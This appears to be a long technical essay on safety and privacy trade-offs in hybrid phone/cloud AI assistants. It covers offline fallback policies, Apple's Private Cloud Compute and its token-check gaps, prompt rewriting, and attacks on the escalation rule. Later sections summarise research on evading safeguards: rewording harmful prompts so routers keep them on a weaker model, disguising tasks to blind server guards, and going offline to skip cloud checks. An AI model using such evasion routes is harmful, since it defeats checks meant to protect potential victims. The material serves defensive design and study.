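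The quota is harder to foresee. Apple counts PCC requests per iCloud account and allows more for people who pay for iCloud+, but its developer guide and video give no number. In *What signal should drive fallback for PrivateCloudComputeLanguageModel*, a developer testing a beta of macOS 27 got 786 answers in a day before PCC refused a request. The block lasted at least 41 minutes and had ended by the next day. On 16 October, another developer reached a limit after about 450 requests on the released version. In both cases, Apple's status check still showed that the user was below the limit and not approaching it. A failed request may therefore be the first sign that the quota is gone.

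Few people make hundreds of requests a day. But the first developer notes that all of Apple's AI features share the allowance, so someone who spent the afternoon generating quizzes from a textbook could find the cloud model unavailable when they asked about paracetamol that evening.

### Answer anyway, refuse, or something in between

If a PCC request fails for lack of a network, Apple tells developers to retry it on the local model, which is a fail-open design. When the quota is exhausted, the sample app in Apple's video disables the button that sends the request and offers the user a way to get a higher limit, which is closer to fail-closed. Apple bases neither suggestion on risk. An app that followed both would give a weaker answer when offline and no answer when the quota ran out, even to the same question. The developer makes the final choice, and both developers in the forum thread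 fall back to the local model when PCC refuses a request.

Google's tool for Android also treats the causes differently. In "prefer in cloud" mode, the app uses the phone's model when the phone is offline but reports an error after any other failure. In "only in cloud" mode, it reports an error whatever the cause. A developer sets the mode when creating the object that handles requests, and an app can create more than one, so it could send flagged requests through an "only in cloud" object and everything else through a "prefer on device" one. Each response records which model wrote it, so the app could label answers that came from the phone.

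A restricted offline mode lies between fail-open and fail-closed. The local model keeps working, but with limits on what it may say or do. For example, it might answer only the less risky flagged requests, or show prepared text instead of its own answer.

To compare the three designs, suppose that the phones in the worked example reach the cloud for 95% of requests, and that outages have nothing to do with what people ask. The rule runs on the phone, so it still flags 4,500 harmful requests and 19,900 harmless ones in every million. Of these, 225 harmful and 995 harmless requests can't get through. The cloud model gives harmful answers to 2% of the 4,275 harmful requests that do, or 85.5. The requests that the rule misses never needed a connection, so they still lead to 150 harmful answers. If the local model answers 30% of the stranded harmful requests harmfully, the totals from the earlier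 formula become:

Fail-open: 150 + 85.5 + 0.3 × 225 = 303

Fail-closed: 150 + 85.5 = 235.5

The fail-closed total is slightly below the original 240 because the phone also refuses a few requests that the cloud model would have answered harmfully. However, failing closed also makes the phone refuse 995 harmless requests, about 15 for each harmful answer that a fail-open phone would have added.

Suppose that in the restricted mode, the phone applies a second, higher threshold when it is offline, and the local model may answer flagged requests that score below it. If 20% of the stranded harmful requests and 70% of the stranded harmless ones score below it, the local model receives 45 harmful requests and gives harmful answers to 13.5 of them.

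| Offline design | Harmful answers per million requests | Harmless requests the phone refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-open | 303 | 0 |
| Restricted | 249 | About 299 |
| Fail-closed | 235.5 | 995 |

With these invented figures, the restricted mode avoids most of the extra harmful answers and most of the refusals. This depends on a score that can rank the flagged requests well against each other, which is harder than separating them from ordinary traffic.

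The gap between the designs widens as the connection gets worse. At 80% availability, the fail-open phones would give 492 harmful answers. The fail-closed phones would give 222, but would also refuse 3,980 harmless requests.

### When people choose to be offline

The figure of 303 assumes that outages are random, but anyone can switch on flight mode before asking for something harmful. If people did this for 500 of the 5,000 harmful requests, fail-open phones would give 150 harmful answers to those 500 and about 273 to the other 4,500, for a total of 423. Average availability would fall only from 95% to 94.95%. If everyone with a harmful request went offline, the total would reach 1,500, the same as with no cloud model.

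If phones fail closed, the same behaviour would reduce the total to 227 in the first case and 150 in the second. Switching to flight mode doesn't help a person if the phone then refuses every request the rule flags, although they can still get around this by modifying the software so that it never calls the server.

Honest users can also be offline more often than average when they need urgent help. People have accidents on mountains and at sea, where the signal is poor, so the cloud may be out of reach for far more than 5% of urgent medical questions. An average availability of 95% could mean that every user loses the cloud for one request in 20, or that one user in 20 never has it. Designers should therefore measure availability separately for flagged requests and check how it varies between users.

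### What browsers did about unreachable servers

Browser developers have faced a similar choice. A browser verifies a website's identity using its certificate, a signed statement that ties the site's name to an encryption key. The issuer can revoke a certificate early, for example because someone may have stolen the key, so browsers used to check with the issuer's server that a certificate was still valid. If the server didn't reply, the browser could reject the certificate ("hard-fail", equivalent to fail-closed) or accept it ("soft-fail", equivalent to fail-open).

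ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a blog post by a Google Chrome engineer, explains why all browsers chose to accept a certificate they could not check. Connections to the servers used for checking sometimes failed for no good reason. Hotel Wi-Fi login pages often needed a certificate while the network blocked the server that could confirm it. And if browsers had rejected every unchecked certificate, an attacker could have made many websites unreachable by taking down one issuer's server.

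But accepting unchecked certificates had a serious flaw. To misuse a stolen key, an attacker needed control of the victim's connection, and with that control could usually block the check too. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) compared the result to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". The checks also slowed browsing, even when they achieved nothing. According to Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox*, a blocked check could delay a page for up to 15 seconds.

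Browsers solved much of this by moving the information onto the device. Chrome began sending its users a regularly updated list of important revocations. An attacker can still block the updates, but must do so from the time the issuer revokes the certificate until the attack, which is much harder than blocking a single check. Microsoft's Edge team decided in 2018 to follow Chrome in dropping most live checks, according to text/plain's *Certificate Revocation in Microsoft Edge* (2022). Chrome's list was never complete, and Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) puts its coverage at about 1% of revocations. Desktop Firefox now stores a compressed record of all revoked certificates that appear in public certificate logs. It updates the record every 12 hours and downloads about 300 kilobytes a day.

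Fail-closed checking, which blocks access when a check cannot be completed, is still used where one organization controls both the device and the checking server. Tenable's *CIS Google Chrome L2 v2.1.0.audit*, a security checklist for Chrome, recommends it for certificates whose issuer the organization has installed itself, and warns that staff will be unable to open those sites if the checking server goes down. A hospital with its own cloud model could likewise have its staff's assistant withhold answers to risky requests when the model cannot be reached, since the hospital can keep the server running and give staff another way to get an answer.

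The designer of a hybrid assistant can partly copy the browsers by putting safety information on the phone before the user needs it. A certificate is either revoked or not, and a record of about four million revocations fits easily on a computer, but nobody could store a safe answer to every question people might ask. The stakes also differ, since refusing to open a web page seldom puts anyone in physical danger.

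A browser's user is the attacker's intended victim and wants the check to work, but someone seeking help to poison a person wants it to fail and can take the phone offline. Against that person, a fail-open assistant is even weaker protection than a soft-fail browser. But nobody is trying to cut off the person with the paracetamol question, so a cloud model that answers 95% of the time helps them a lot. ImperialViolet's 2014 post makes a similar exception for signed programs that arrive by email, because an attacker who can send an email usually can't block the check on the signature.

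### When refusing is the dangerous choice

Suppose two people are walking in the mountains without a signal. One cuts his leg badly in a fall, and the other types, "He's losing a lot of blood and there's glass in the cut. What do I do?" The rule correctly flags the question as high-stakes, so a phone that fails closed doesn't answer. Heavy bleeding can kill within minutes, long before the walkers reach a signal.

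The escalation threshold compared the local model with the cloud model. Offline, the choice is between the local model's answer and no answer. Let g be the probability that the local answer helps and B the good it then does, and let h be the probability that it harms and D the damage. The phone should answer if

g × B > h × D

If the local model helps 80% of the time and harms 8% of the time, answering is better than not answering unless a harmful answer does more than ten times as much harm as a helpful one does good. That is unlikely for severe bleeding, where a helpful answer may save a life.

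The paracetamol question calls for the opposite approach. If the phone doesn't give permission to take more tablets, the user has a headache for a few more hours, while a wrong "yes" could damage their liver. Even without knowing the answer, the phone can safely tell them to take no more until they can ask a pharmacist. A single offline policy for all medical questions would therefore be wrong for one of these people, so the rule should depend on whether waiting is itself dangerous.

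A fail-open phone may not answer the walker either. In the forum thread *Foundation Models*, about a health app whose prompts all failed on the iOS 27 beta, a second developer reported that the local model kept refusing legitimate prompts in a journaling app. An app that fell back on this model could refuse in an emergency even though its developer never chose a fail-closed design.

For common emergencies, the phone can instead store first-aid cards written by clinicians and show them word for word. The card for this wound would say to leave the glass in and press firmly on either side of it. The assistant should also suggest trying the emergency number, because a phone with no signal from its own operator can often make that call through another network, and some phones can contact the emergency services by satellite. If the cloud is unreachable because of a server failure or an exhausted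 quota, ordinary calls still work, so the assistant needs to check the cause before telling anyone they are cut off.

The other case is a person in crisis. Suppose someone alone on a night train, with no signal for the next hour, writes, "Everyone would be better off without me." An error saying that the feature needs a connection could feel like another rejection to someone who may have told nobody else. But an hour's unsupervised conversation with a small model is also risky, because the model might agree that things are hopeless or, if asked, describe a way to die.

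A crisis line's number doesn't help until the signal returns, so the prepared reply has to include something the person can do in the meantime. It could encourage them to sit near other people and to move away from anything they might use to hurt themselves. If they have saved a safety plan on the phone, the assistant could also open it. A safety plan is a short list of coping steps and contacts that clinicians help patients write in advance. With the person's agreement, the assistant could call a friend or a crisis line once there is a signal. The local model could continue the conversation under a strict filter for information about methods of self-harm. Crisis counsellors would need to write and test all of this, because a badly worded message could harm everyone who received it.

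### Preparing the phone

The designer can combine several preparations, each of which covers a different kind of risk.

| Prepared in advance | What it does offline | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| First-aid cards and lists of drug ingredients | Gives correct facts without relying on the local model's memory | Covers only the situations that someone foresaw |
| A crisis message and a saved safety plan | Gives the person something to do at once | Depends on the phone recognizing a crisis |
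| A queue for payments, emails and deletions | Holds risky actions until the cloud model can check them | The user may no longer want the action when the phone reconnects |
| A record of flagged requests | Lets the server review the offline answers later | The user may delete it, and it is sensitive if someone else finds it |
| A time limit on offline use | Stops answers on some subjects after, say, 30 days without contact | Affects sailors as well as people avoiding the check |

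The time limit comes from the debate over certificate revocation. ImperialViolet's 2014 post suggested certificates that last only a few days, so that a stolen key soon becomes useless even if no revocation arrives. A phone could similarly stop answering questions about dangerous chemicals once its rules were a month old, but it should always keep showing first-aid cards.

### A local model that checks its own answers

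Many high-stakes questions will match no card, and the phone then has only the local model's answer and any information it can gather about that answer. HARISSA, a system published in September 2026, addresses this situation. Alkiek and colleagues designed it for organizations, such as some hospitals, that can't send data to a cloud model, so it always runs without one.

HARISSA uses two probes on the local model's hidden states. One works before the model has written anything and estimates whether it will get the question right. The other is the probe described earlier, which checks the finished answer. Alkiek and colleagues trained the model further so that both states would predict correctness better, which barely changed its answers. The system then proceeds in order of cost:

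1. If the first probe predicts that a quick, direct answer will fail, the model skips it.
2. Otherwise the model answers directly, and the second probe checks the result.
3. If the direct answer fails the check, or the model skipped it, the model reasons at length and answers again.
4. If that answer also fails the check, the system withholds it and passes the question to a person.

In the main test, which used a single model with 4 billion parameters, the first probe was too weak on medical questions to justify skipping the direct answer, so the tuned system always wrote that answer first. The first probe's AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.83 for the probe on the finished answer.

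On questions in the style of American medical licensing exams, it had these results:

| Method | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 78.8% | 9.8 s |
| Always reason first | 86.2% | 81.0 s |
| HARISSA, answering every question | 85.7% | 33.0 s |

HARISSA used reasoning on only 29% of the questions and lost half a percentage point. The time saved depends on the model. With another model, Cogito, HARISSA used reasoning on every question in this set and saved no time.

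Alkiek and colleagues then let the system withhold answers. It withheld 8.7% of them, which cut wrong answers from 14.3% of all questions to 9.7%. That was nearly four times the reduction from withholding the same number at random. Almost half of the withheld answers would have been right, and about one in ten of the answers it gave was wrong. On a harder set of medical questions, it had to withhold 23.7% of answers to cut the wrong ones from 31.5% to 17.4%.

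These were multiple-choice questions. The check predicts whether an answer is correct, so it could help with the paracetamol question but not with a request for a poison. The times come from a data-centre processor. The phone in the earlier timing example generates 26 tokens a second, so it would take about three minutes to produce the average reasoned answer and more than 20 seconds to produce a direct one. For the bleeding walker, the phone should show the first-aid card immediately and then have the model work on the details.

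HARISSA also assumes that someone else can take over when it withholds an answer. A nurse in a clinic can ask a doctor, but the walker on the mountain has no one else to ask, so showing a doubtful answer with a clear warning would be better than withholding it.

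## When privacy and safety call for different routes

Some people with a good connection still don't want their question to leave the phone. They may be asking how to stop cutting themselves, whether a partner's behaviour counts as abuse, what a positive HIV test means, or what to do after hitting a cyclist and driving off. Few users would want a company to keep a record of such questions, and a bad answer to any of them could do serious harm.

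Small models can also be furthest behind on these subjects. In *Need to Know*, Huang, Cao and Yang (2026) gave exam-style medical questions to models with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters, which answered 34.0%, 47.3% and 60.7% correctly. The cloud model, GPT-4o, scored 79.5%. On more general requests, a judge rated the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models' answers at least as good as GPT-4o's in 87% to 90% of cases. These models are old now, and Huang and colleagues give no separate results for self-harm or abuse, where the gap could differ.

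The table gives an example of each combination of privacy and risk, with the route that each priority would favour.

| | Low safety risk | High safety risk |
|---|---|---|
| Low privacy sensitivity | "How long should I boil an egg?" Privacy: either. Safety: either. | "Can I clean a drain with bleach and vinegar?" Privacy: either. Safety: cloud. |
| High privacy sensitivity | "Make this love letter less formal." Privacy: phone. Safety: either. | "I keep cutting myself and I can't stop." Privacy: phone. Safety: cloud. |

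Privacy and safety conflict only for requests in the bottom-right cell, but a rule that escalates by risk is designed to find those requests, so the better it works, the more of a user's most private questions it sends to the cloud.

Keeping a question on the phone doesn't hide it from people who can unlock the phone. Someone planning to leave a violent partner who knows their passcode may have more to fear from the partner reading the question than from sending it to a server.

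### How Private Cloud Compute protects a request

A cloud model has to read a request to answer it, so Apple couldn't use end-to-end encryption, which would hide the request from the server. Private Cloud Compute (PCC) lets the server read the request but is meant to stop anyone from keeping or copying it. Apple's 2024 announcement of the system, *Private Cloud Compute*, sets out five requirements.

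| Requirement | What Apple promises | How Apple enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | The server uses the data only to answer the request and keeps none of it | The server deletes the data after replying, and each restart makes anything left on its disk unreadable |
| Enforceable guarantees | Privacy depends on technical limits and not on staff following rules | The phone encrypts the request for particular servers, and the machines that pass it along have no key |
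| No privileged runtime access | Apple's staff can't see user data, even while repairing a fault | The servers have no remote login, debugging tools or general-purpose logging |
| Non-targetability | An attacker can't single out one user without attacking the whole system | Another company's relay hides the phone's network address, and the request carries an anonymous credential |
| Verifiable transparency | Researchers can check which software is running | Apple keeps a public, permanent list of software versions and publishes the software itself |

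Attestation connects these protections. Before the phone sends anything, each server must prove cryptographically which software it is running. The phone encrypts the request only for servers whose software is on the public list. Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish a listed version, so a server could handle requests for weeks before researchers can inspect its software.

In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, under the same five requirements. The servers there use Intel and Nvidia processor features that isolate a program's memory from the rest of the machine. As further protection, Apple keeps a tamper-evident record of every Google machine in the system, and for parts that could leak user data it requires proof from at least two independent suppliers. Apple also controls the software, and its devices trust only versions it has approved.

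Apple said in June that the Google servers would gradually gain the full set of protections over the summer preview, and that an updated security guide would follow later in the year. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* argued that, until outsiders could inspect the new arrangement, users largely had to take Apple's word that it was secure. Florian Schaub, a privacy researcher quoted in the article, pointed out that consumers often can't inspect code themselves, though publishing it helps others check Apple's claims.

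Apple's strongest model, Cloud Pro, runs on those Google servers. A rule that sent the riskiest questions to the strongest model would therefore send them to the part of PCC that outsiders have had the least time to examine.

### Safety checks on a server that forgets

PCC can still check a request while answering it. A guard model can read the whole question and the draft answer. Dittmar and colleagues note that Apple's service applies filters similar to those of other AI services. Apple promises to use the data only to do what the user asked. Refusing a dangerous request arguably keeps that promise, because a refusal is part of answering, but passing the request to a human reviewer would break it.

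| Safety tool | Can PCC use it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model on the request and answer | Yes | The server still has the text |
| Check on earlier messages | Yes, if the phone sends them | The server remembers nothing itself |
| Limit on the number of requests | Yes | Apple can count anonymous tokens without reading anything |
| Count of flagged requests | In principle | Measurements can leave a server if Apple has specified and audited them in advance |
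| Log of harmful requests | No | The server keeps no user data after it replies |
| Search for patterns across requests | No | Nothing remains to compare |
| Human review | No | Apple's staff can't read the requests |

Pattern searches matter when someone splits a harmful project into harmless-looking questions. A person planning a poisoning could ask on Monday how a chemical tastes and on Thursday what symptoms it causes. A provider that keeps logs could connect the two questions through the person's account, but a PCC server would receive them as unrelated.

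Apple could measure how well its guards work without logs by having its own testers send harmful prompts to the live service and record the answers. Testers know what they sent, so nobody has to read a user's words. This would show how often the guards miss familiar kinds of request, but it wouldn't show what new kinds people have invented.

Apple can also act against abuse without reading requests. An eligible device receives a long-lived token that Apple can't connect to the device's owner. The device exchanges this token for batches of single-use tokens, and Apple can limit the exchange or block the long-lived token. According to Apple's documentation, the device also includes the long-lived token in each encrypted request for use in future measures against abuse.

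In Dittmar and colleagues' tests, the servers did not check that token's signature, which proves that Apple issued it. A request still needed a valid single-use token, so the gap didn't open the service to everyone. But banning an abuser's token would achieve little if the servers accepted a made-up replacement. Apple acknowledged the reports and clarified its documentation but did not change the checks.

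Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Private to Tell* that the server software already contains the check but does not enforce it by default. They also reported a separate weakness that let one person use up another's allowance, and warned that anonymity would make the abuser very hard to trace. Apple paid the researchers a bounty, made token theft harder in macOS 26.2 and was working on further fixes, according to Help Net Security's *Apple Intelligence flaw kept stolen tokens reusable on another device*.

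Switching the check on would weaken privacy if Apple then used the tokens to recognize repeat abusers, because the same tokens could also show that two innocent questions came from the same phone. Dittmar and colleagues found that the server handling a request already receives enough information to link a single-use token to the long-lived one behind it. Apple limits the risk by not giving that information to any other part of the system.

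### Rewriting the question before it leaves

A phone could also remove private details from a question before sending it. In *PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024), a local model writes a new prompt without the details, a cloud model answers it, and the local model adapts that answer to the original question. The researchers tested this system on 237 requests that people had sent to ChatGPT. A language model judged whether each answer was at least as good as ChatGPT's original answer, and what share of the private details had reached the cloud.

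| Method | Answers at least as good | Private details that reached the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini with the original request | 88.2% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini with private details blanked out | 77.2% | 0% |
| Rewriting by a local model with 1 billion parameters | 58.0% | 39.3% |
| Rewriting by a local model with 3 billion parameters | 60.9% | 24.9% |
| Rewriting by a local model with 8 billion parameters | 85.5% | 7.5% |
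| The same 8-billion-parameter model without the cloud | 81.5% | None sent |

Rewriting with the largest of these models, which has 8 billion parameters, preserved much more quality than blanking out the details. But a model of that size was too slow for conversation on the phone that Ehsani and colleagues tested, and the 3-billion-parameter model, the size of Apple's standard local model, let through a quarter of the details. The 8-billion-parameter model also did nearly as well without the cloud, and using the cloud added only 4 percentage points.

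The requests came from job applications, business and finance, and quoted emails, where the private details are mostly names and companies. Li and colleagues acknowledge that medical conditions and sexual preferences are harder to find and remove. These details are also often what the question is about, so removing them makes it unanswerable, which *Privacy-R1* (2025) calls "utility collapse". *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) suggests that the local model could consult the cloud for only some requests.

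Huang and colleagues tried to remove only the personal details a task doesn't need. A peanut allergy, for example, should stay in a request for hiking snacks but be removed from a request for help with a computer program. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to do this by rewarding it for keeping necessary details and penalizing it whenever it left in an unnecessary one. On the medical questions, this rewriter combined with GPT-4o and the 7-billion-parameter local model got 62.0% right, up from 47.3% for the local model alone. With the 8-billion-parameter local model, the score rose from 60.7% to 66.7%. GPT-4o scored 79.5% on the original questions, so rewriting still lost much of the benefit of using the cloud model.

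The rewriter kept only 71.0% of the necessary medical details. By the main measure, it let an unnecessary private detail through in 4.2% of medical requests. But when another language model checked rewritten requests for a wider range of leaks, including details that are harmless alone but could together identify someone, it found at least one leak in 68.4% of them. The rewriter also invented private details in 6.6% of cases. In one, it added a pet Chihuahua to a question about a child who had suddenly turned pale.

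### Does rewriting remove the warning signs?

None of these experiments measured whether a safety check still works on the rewritten text. One of Huang and colleagues' examples suggests it might not. A user asks how to tell a partner about their father's schizophrenia, and adds that they are terrified, out of work and running through their savings. The rewritten request keeps the father's illness but drops the fear and the money worries. This is a good rewrite by the researchers' standard, because the task doesn't need those details. But a check for distress would receive only a calm question about how to start a conversation.

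This can also happen to more dangerous requests. In these invented examples, the middle column keeps only what the task seems to need.

| Original request | Rewritten for the task | Warning sign removed |
|---|---|---|
| "I've lost my job and can't see the point any more. How much paracetamol is too much?" | "What is the maximum dose of paracetamol?" | Possible suicidal intent |
| "My boyfriend goes through my phone every night. How do I clear my call history?" | "How do I clear my call history?" | A controlling partner |
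| "My ex has blocked me everywhere. How do I find out where she works now?" | "How do I find out where someone works?" | Possible stalking |
| "I took two paracetamol at noon and a cold remedy at two. Can I take more now?" | The same | None |

Removing only names, addresses and account numbers would leave all these warning signs in place. But a rewriter may also treat age as private, and a 13-year-old often needs a different answer from an adult.

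Removing identifying details does little to hide what a person is trying to do. In *Ask Without Telling*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked a cloud model to guess the purpose of 100 tasks after a local model had replaced sensitive values with placeholders. Its first guess was right 93% to 99% of the time. Their system, PriCon, disguises the task as a different problem with the same mathematical structure. For example, a health authority that has to share scarce supplies between hospitals might ask the cloud model to find the cheapest route through a communications network. The local model then translates the method back into hospitals and supplies. With the full disguise, the cloud model's first guess was almost never right, and every task still succeeded.

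PriCon would make a server guard nearly useless, because it disguises the purpose that the guard has to check. Wang and colleagues describe only ordinary tasks, such as budgeting and programming, and assume that the local device is trustworthy. A safety designer can't make that assumption, because someone with a harmful project could use the same technique to get help from a cloud model that would have refused the original request. PriCon also averaged 5.6 to 7.2 exchanges with the cloud per task. Wang and colleagues say it is poorly suited to questions about the effects of a particular medicine, because the answer depends on which medicine it is.

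The phone should therefore run its own guard on the original words before it rewrites them. It could then attach the result to the rewritten request, so that the cloud model receives "What is the maximum dose of paracetamol?" with a note that the user may be suicidal. To measure how much the rewriting impairs a server guard, a tester could give the guard both versions of each request and count the verdicts that change.

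### Sending only a label

A phone could send the server only a label, such as "self-harm, severe", without the user's question. The server would return the latest advice from crisis counsellors or stricter settings for the local model. The phone would still have to encrypt the label, because the subject alone may be what the user most wants to hide.

As with Chrome's scam detector, the server couldn't correct the phone's judgment. The phone could also store most of the server's advice in advance, so sending a label would add little except newer advice.

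Labels are more useful for counting how often people ask about a danger. A long-established survey method called randomized response can do this without exposing anyone. Suppose a million phones each report whether their guard has flagged a question about self-harm that day. Each phone first tosses a virtual coin. If it lands heads, the phone reports the truth. If it lands tails, the phone tosses again and reports "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. If p is the true share of phones with a flagged question, the share that report "yes" is

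y = p/2 + 1/4

so the developer can estimate p as 2y − 1/2. If 25.25% of phones report "yes", the estimate is 0.5%, with a margin of error of about 0.17 percentage points. A single "yes" reveals little, because a quarter of the phones with nothing to report also send one.

A developer could use this to notice that questions about self-harm had doubled in a week. But if the same phone reports every day for a year, its reports gradually reveal the truth about its owner. The count also omits every question that the phone's guard missed.

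### Asking the user

A phone could also ask permission before it sends a sensitive question to the cloud. Apple's 2025 software didn't tell users when it was using Private Cloud Compute (PCC) or let them choose local models only, so asking would give people more control.

Frequent permission prompts would soon become tiresome. In the worked example, the rule escalated 2.44% of all requests, so someone who made 20 requests a day would see a prompt about every two days, and more than four in five prompts would be false alarms. People who see a prompt that often tend to tap whichever button dismisses it. It would be better to ask once, when the user sets up the phone, and let them choose by subject. Someone might allow medical questions to go to the cloud but keep questions about their marriage on the phone.

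To estimate the effect of refusals, suppose the worked example's rates apply to 5,000 high-stakes questions from people who want honest help. The rule flags 4,500, and 20% of those users decline to send their questions to the cloud. The local model then answers 900 extra questions and gives harmful answers to 30% of them. Total harmful answers rise from 240 to 492, the same as when fail-open phones could reach the cloud only 80% of the time. Some users will think the added risk is reasonable in exchange for privacy, and adults take larger risks with their health every day. But they can choose sensibly only if the phone displays a warning that its own answer is less reliable.

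Asking users for consent before sending a request to the cloud model works badly against harmful requests, because a person who wants help with a poisoning will decline. If the local model then answered, declining would avoid the check as effectively as switching to flight mode, and more easily. For these requests, a user who declines the check should get no answer. Users also can't consent on behalf of others. Someone who asks about a friend's abortion or a brother's drug use may upload that person's private information without their knowledge.

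### A guard inside the private server

A private server can run both the guard and the larger model. The phone encrypts the full question for that server, the guard checks it with no warning signs removed, the larger model answers, and the server deletes everything. Apple already has servers that can do this. Among the partial solutions, this one seems best for high-stakes questions because the user gets the better model and the company gets no record.

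The guard could also return its verdict with the answer, so the phone could add the verdict to its own record of refusals. Most people would leave this record alone, but a determined attacker would delete it or alter the software that sends it.

The server deletes the requests, though, so the company could study the guard's mistakes only with help from testers and volunteers. If the company published the server's software with the guard included, attackers could also try rewordings on their own computers until one passed.

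Publishing the guard's rules as part of the software would help here too, because a company that secretly added political protest to the list of forbidden subjects would risk discovery. As with Apple's photo plan, though, a government could still demand the change openly.

### Should the check be compulsory?

The same fear of new demands comes up in the debate over client-side scanning, in which software on a person's own device searches their files or messages and reports what it finds. Apple's abandoned plan to check photos was one example. Supporters argue that without scanning, encryption hides serious crimes, and that software looking only for known illegal pictures reveals nothing about anyone else. Opponents reply that scanning makes a device work against its owner. They also worry about false matches and wider searches, concerns that Apple's plan raised too.

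Checking an assistant differs from scanning private messages between people because the company's own model produces the harmful answer. If that model explains how to poison someone, the company has supplied the explanation, so it has a stronger case for checking the answer than for reading its customers' private messages. A check also needn't report anyone, since it can refuse a request or send it to a better model.

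A compulsory check by the larger model is easiest to justify when the likely victim is someone other than the user. The person in danger of poisoning gets no chance to consent, and the poisoner would switch off an optional check. When only the user is at risk, a compulsory upload is harder to justify, and it may not make users safer. If people stop trusting the assistant with private questions, they may ask a weaker model elsewhere. In the example with 5,000 high-stakes questions, if a fifth of the users leave for a model that gives harmful answers 30% of the time, harmful answers rise to 492, the same number as if the check were optional and a fifth declined it. A compulsory check therefore protects these users better than an optional one only if fewer of them would leave than would decline. Nobody seems to know either number, and a company could measure only how many decline.

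Children are a harder case because they are less able to judge the risk of a bad answer. A check that quietly gives them a better answer is easy to defend, but automatically telling their parents could be dangerous, since the child may be asking about a parent.

Opponents of compulsory checks also point out that anyone determined to do harm can download an unfiltered model and run it on a laptop. Checks on a phone's assistant will not stop that person, but they may stop someone who acts on impulse or doesn't know how to find another model. The checks can be limited to requests that could seriously injure other people. They can run on the phone or inside a private server and refuse a request without reporting it to anyone. If a company also reported flagged requests to the police, innocent people would have a reason to avoid the assistant too, because most flagged requests would be harmless.

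## Attacks on the escalation rule and on files stored on the device

The person who wants a harmful answer often controls the device that runs the check. The attacker can also be someone else, whose text the assistant reads in an email or on a web page.

| Attacker | Can read | Can change | Can gain | Usual victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user who only types | The answers, and often which tier wrote them | The wording and timing of requests | Harmful help from the weaker model, or extra use of the stronger one | Another person, or the developer who pays for the cloud |
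| An outsider whose email or web page the assistant opens | Usually nothing, unless the assistant sends something back | Part of the text that the rule and the models receive | A payment, a message in the user's name or private data | The user |
| An owner who alters the device's software | Any file the owner can unlock, including weights, thresholds and filter lists | The rule, the filters and whatever the phone reports to the server | Everything the local model can write, without refusals | Another person |

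A criminal who controls a phone through malware, or a violent partner who knows the passcode, may be able to do much of what the owner can. In these cases, the owner is the victim. Most owners want a lock that keeps malware out, but some will resent it when it also restricts them.

### When wording changes the route

In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) use the term "control plane" for the part of a system that decides which language model handles each request. Control-plane integrity means that an attacker's inputs can't subvert those decisions. Attacks on the control plane change which model answers, so they differ from jailbreaks, which alter a model's output.

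The definition needs a statement of what the designer wanted. Shafran and colleagues express this as a policy, a yes-or-no test on the record of which model received which request. To control costs, for example, a designer might require that

(requests sent to the strong model) / (all requests) ≤ ε

where ε is the largest share the designer will pay for. An attack succeeds if the attacker's inputs make the record fail this test. A safety designer would need a different policy:

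(risky requests left with the local model) / (all risky requests) ≤ α

A company can't test the safety policy by counting, as it can the cost policy, because it never sees the risky requests that stayed on people's phones.

Shafran and colleagues found that altering the wording of questions could send most of them to the stronger model on four open routers, and some of them on commercial routers, usually without making the answers worse. Their attacker's goal was to get better answers than the application had paid for or to run up its bill. An attacker seeking a harmful answer instead wants to keep the request on the weaker model.

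Shafran and colleagues tested that direction only on ordinary test questions. It moved 9% to 80% of the questions on three routers and at most 5% on the fourth. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) have since tested it on harmful prompts in *RerouteGuard*. They used 50 harmful questions, each in its plain form and in four known disguises, for a total of 250 prompts. They set the same four routers to send about half of the prompts to GPT-4o and half to Mixtral, an older open model. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10.4% of the prompts and Mixtral to 76%. The table gives the most harmful result for each router.

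| Router | Prompts sent to the weaker model, before and after the attack | Harmful answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 50.0%, 96.2% | 42.8%, 73.4% |
| Similarity ranking | 50.4%, 72.6% | 45.2%, 58.9% |
| Language model | 50.0%, 67.0% | 40.4%, 50.8% |
| BERT | 50.0%, 61.4% | 45.2%, 52.4% |

The matrix factorization router's final figure almost exactly matches what the earlier formula predicts when the escalated share of harmful prompts falls from half to under 4%. So the attack seems to have worked by changing which model answered, not by making either model more compliant. But it wasn't reliable, since two of the three methods that Zhang and colleagues tried on the language-model router slightly reduced its harmful answers.

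All four routers estimate which model will give the better answer, and none was built to measure risk. Nobody seems to have run this test on a rule that scores risk. Such a rule might resist attacks better, since a request for a poison still concerns a poison however the user words it. But an attacker would also have more to gain from defeating it.

### Detecting manipulated requests

Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognize manipulated requests before they reach the router. It takes 0.009 seconds on their server and is probably small enough for a phone. In their tests, it caught nearly every manipulated request and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5% of normal ones on average. Other defences did much worse. One existing guard flagged almost every normal request as an attack, and a majority vote among the four routers barely helped, because the same manipulation worked on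 most of them.

These results may be too favourable. The detector's training examples came from the same three attack methods as its test examples, and the tests used manipulated versions of ordinary questions, not harmful ones. Shafran and colleagues tested a filter that looked just as good at first. At one setting, it caught 97% of manipulated questions and wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones. When they adapted their attack to the filter, it caught none at the same setting.

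A detector can miss a new kind of attack even when attackers have not adapted to the detector. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, tested web security systems in which a fast model closes the requests it considers harmless and escalates the rest to a slower examiner. They removed one family of attack at a time from everything used to prepare the fast model. With escalation limited to 5% of harmless requests, a small detector of 149 million parameters escalated only 50% to 81% of one unfamiliar family. It escalated nearly all of the same attacks when its training had included that family. Two large commercial models escalated at least 97.6% of every family, although they may have seen these public attacks in training. A small detector on a phone would probably need frequent updates to catch new kinds of attack.

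### Text that arrives after the decision

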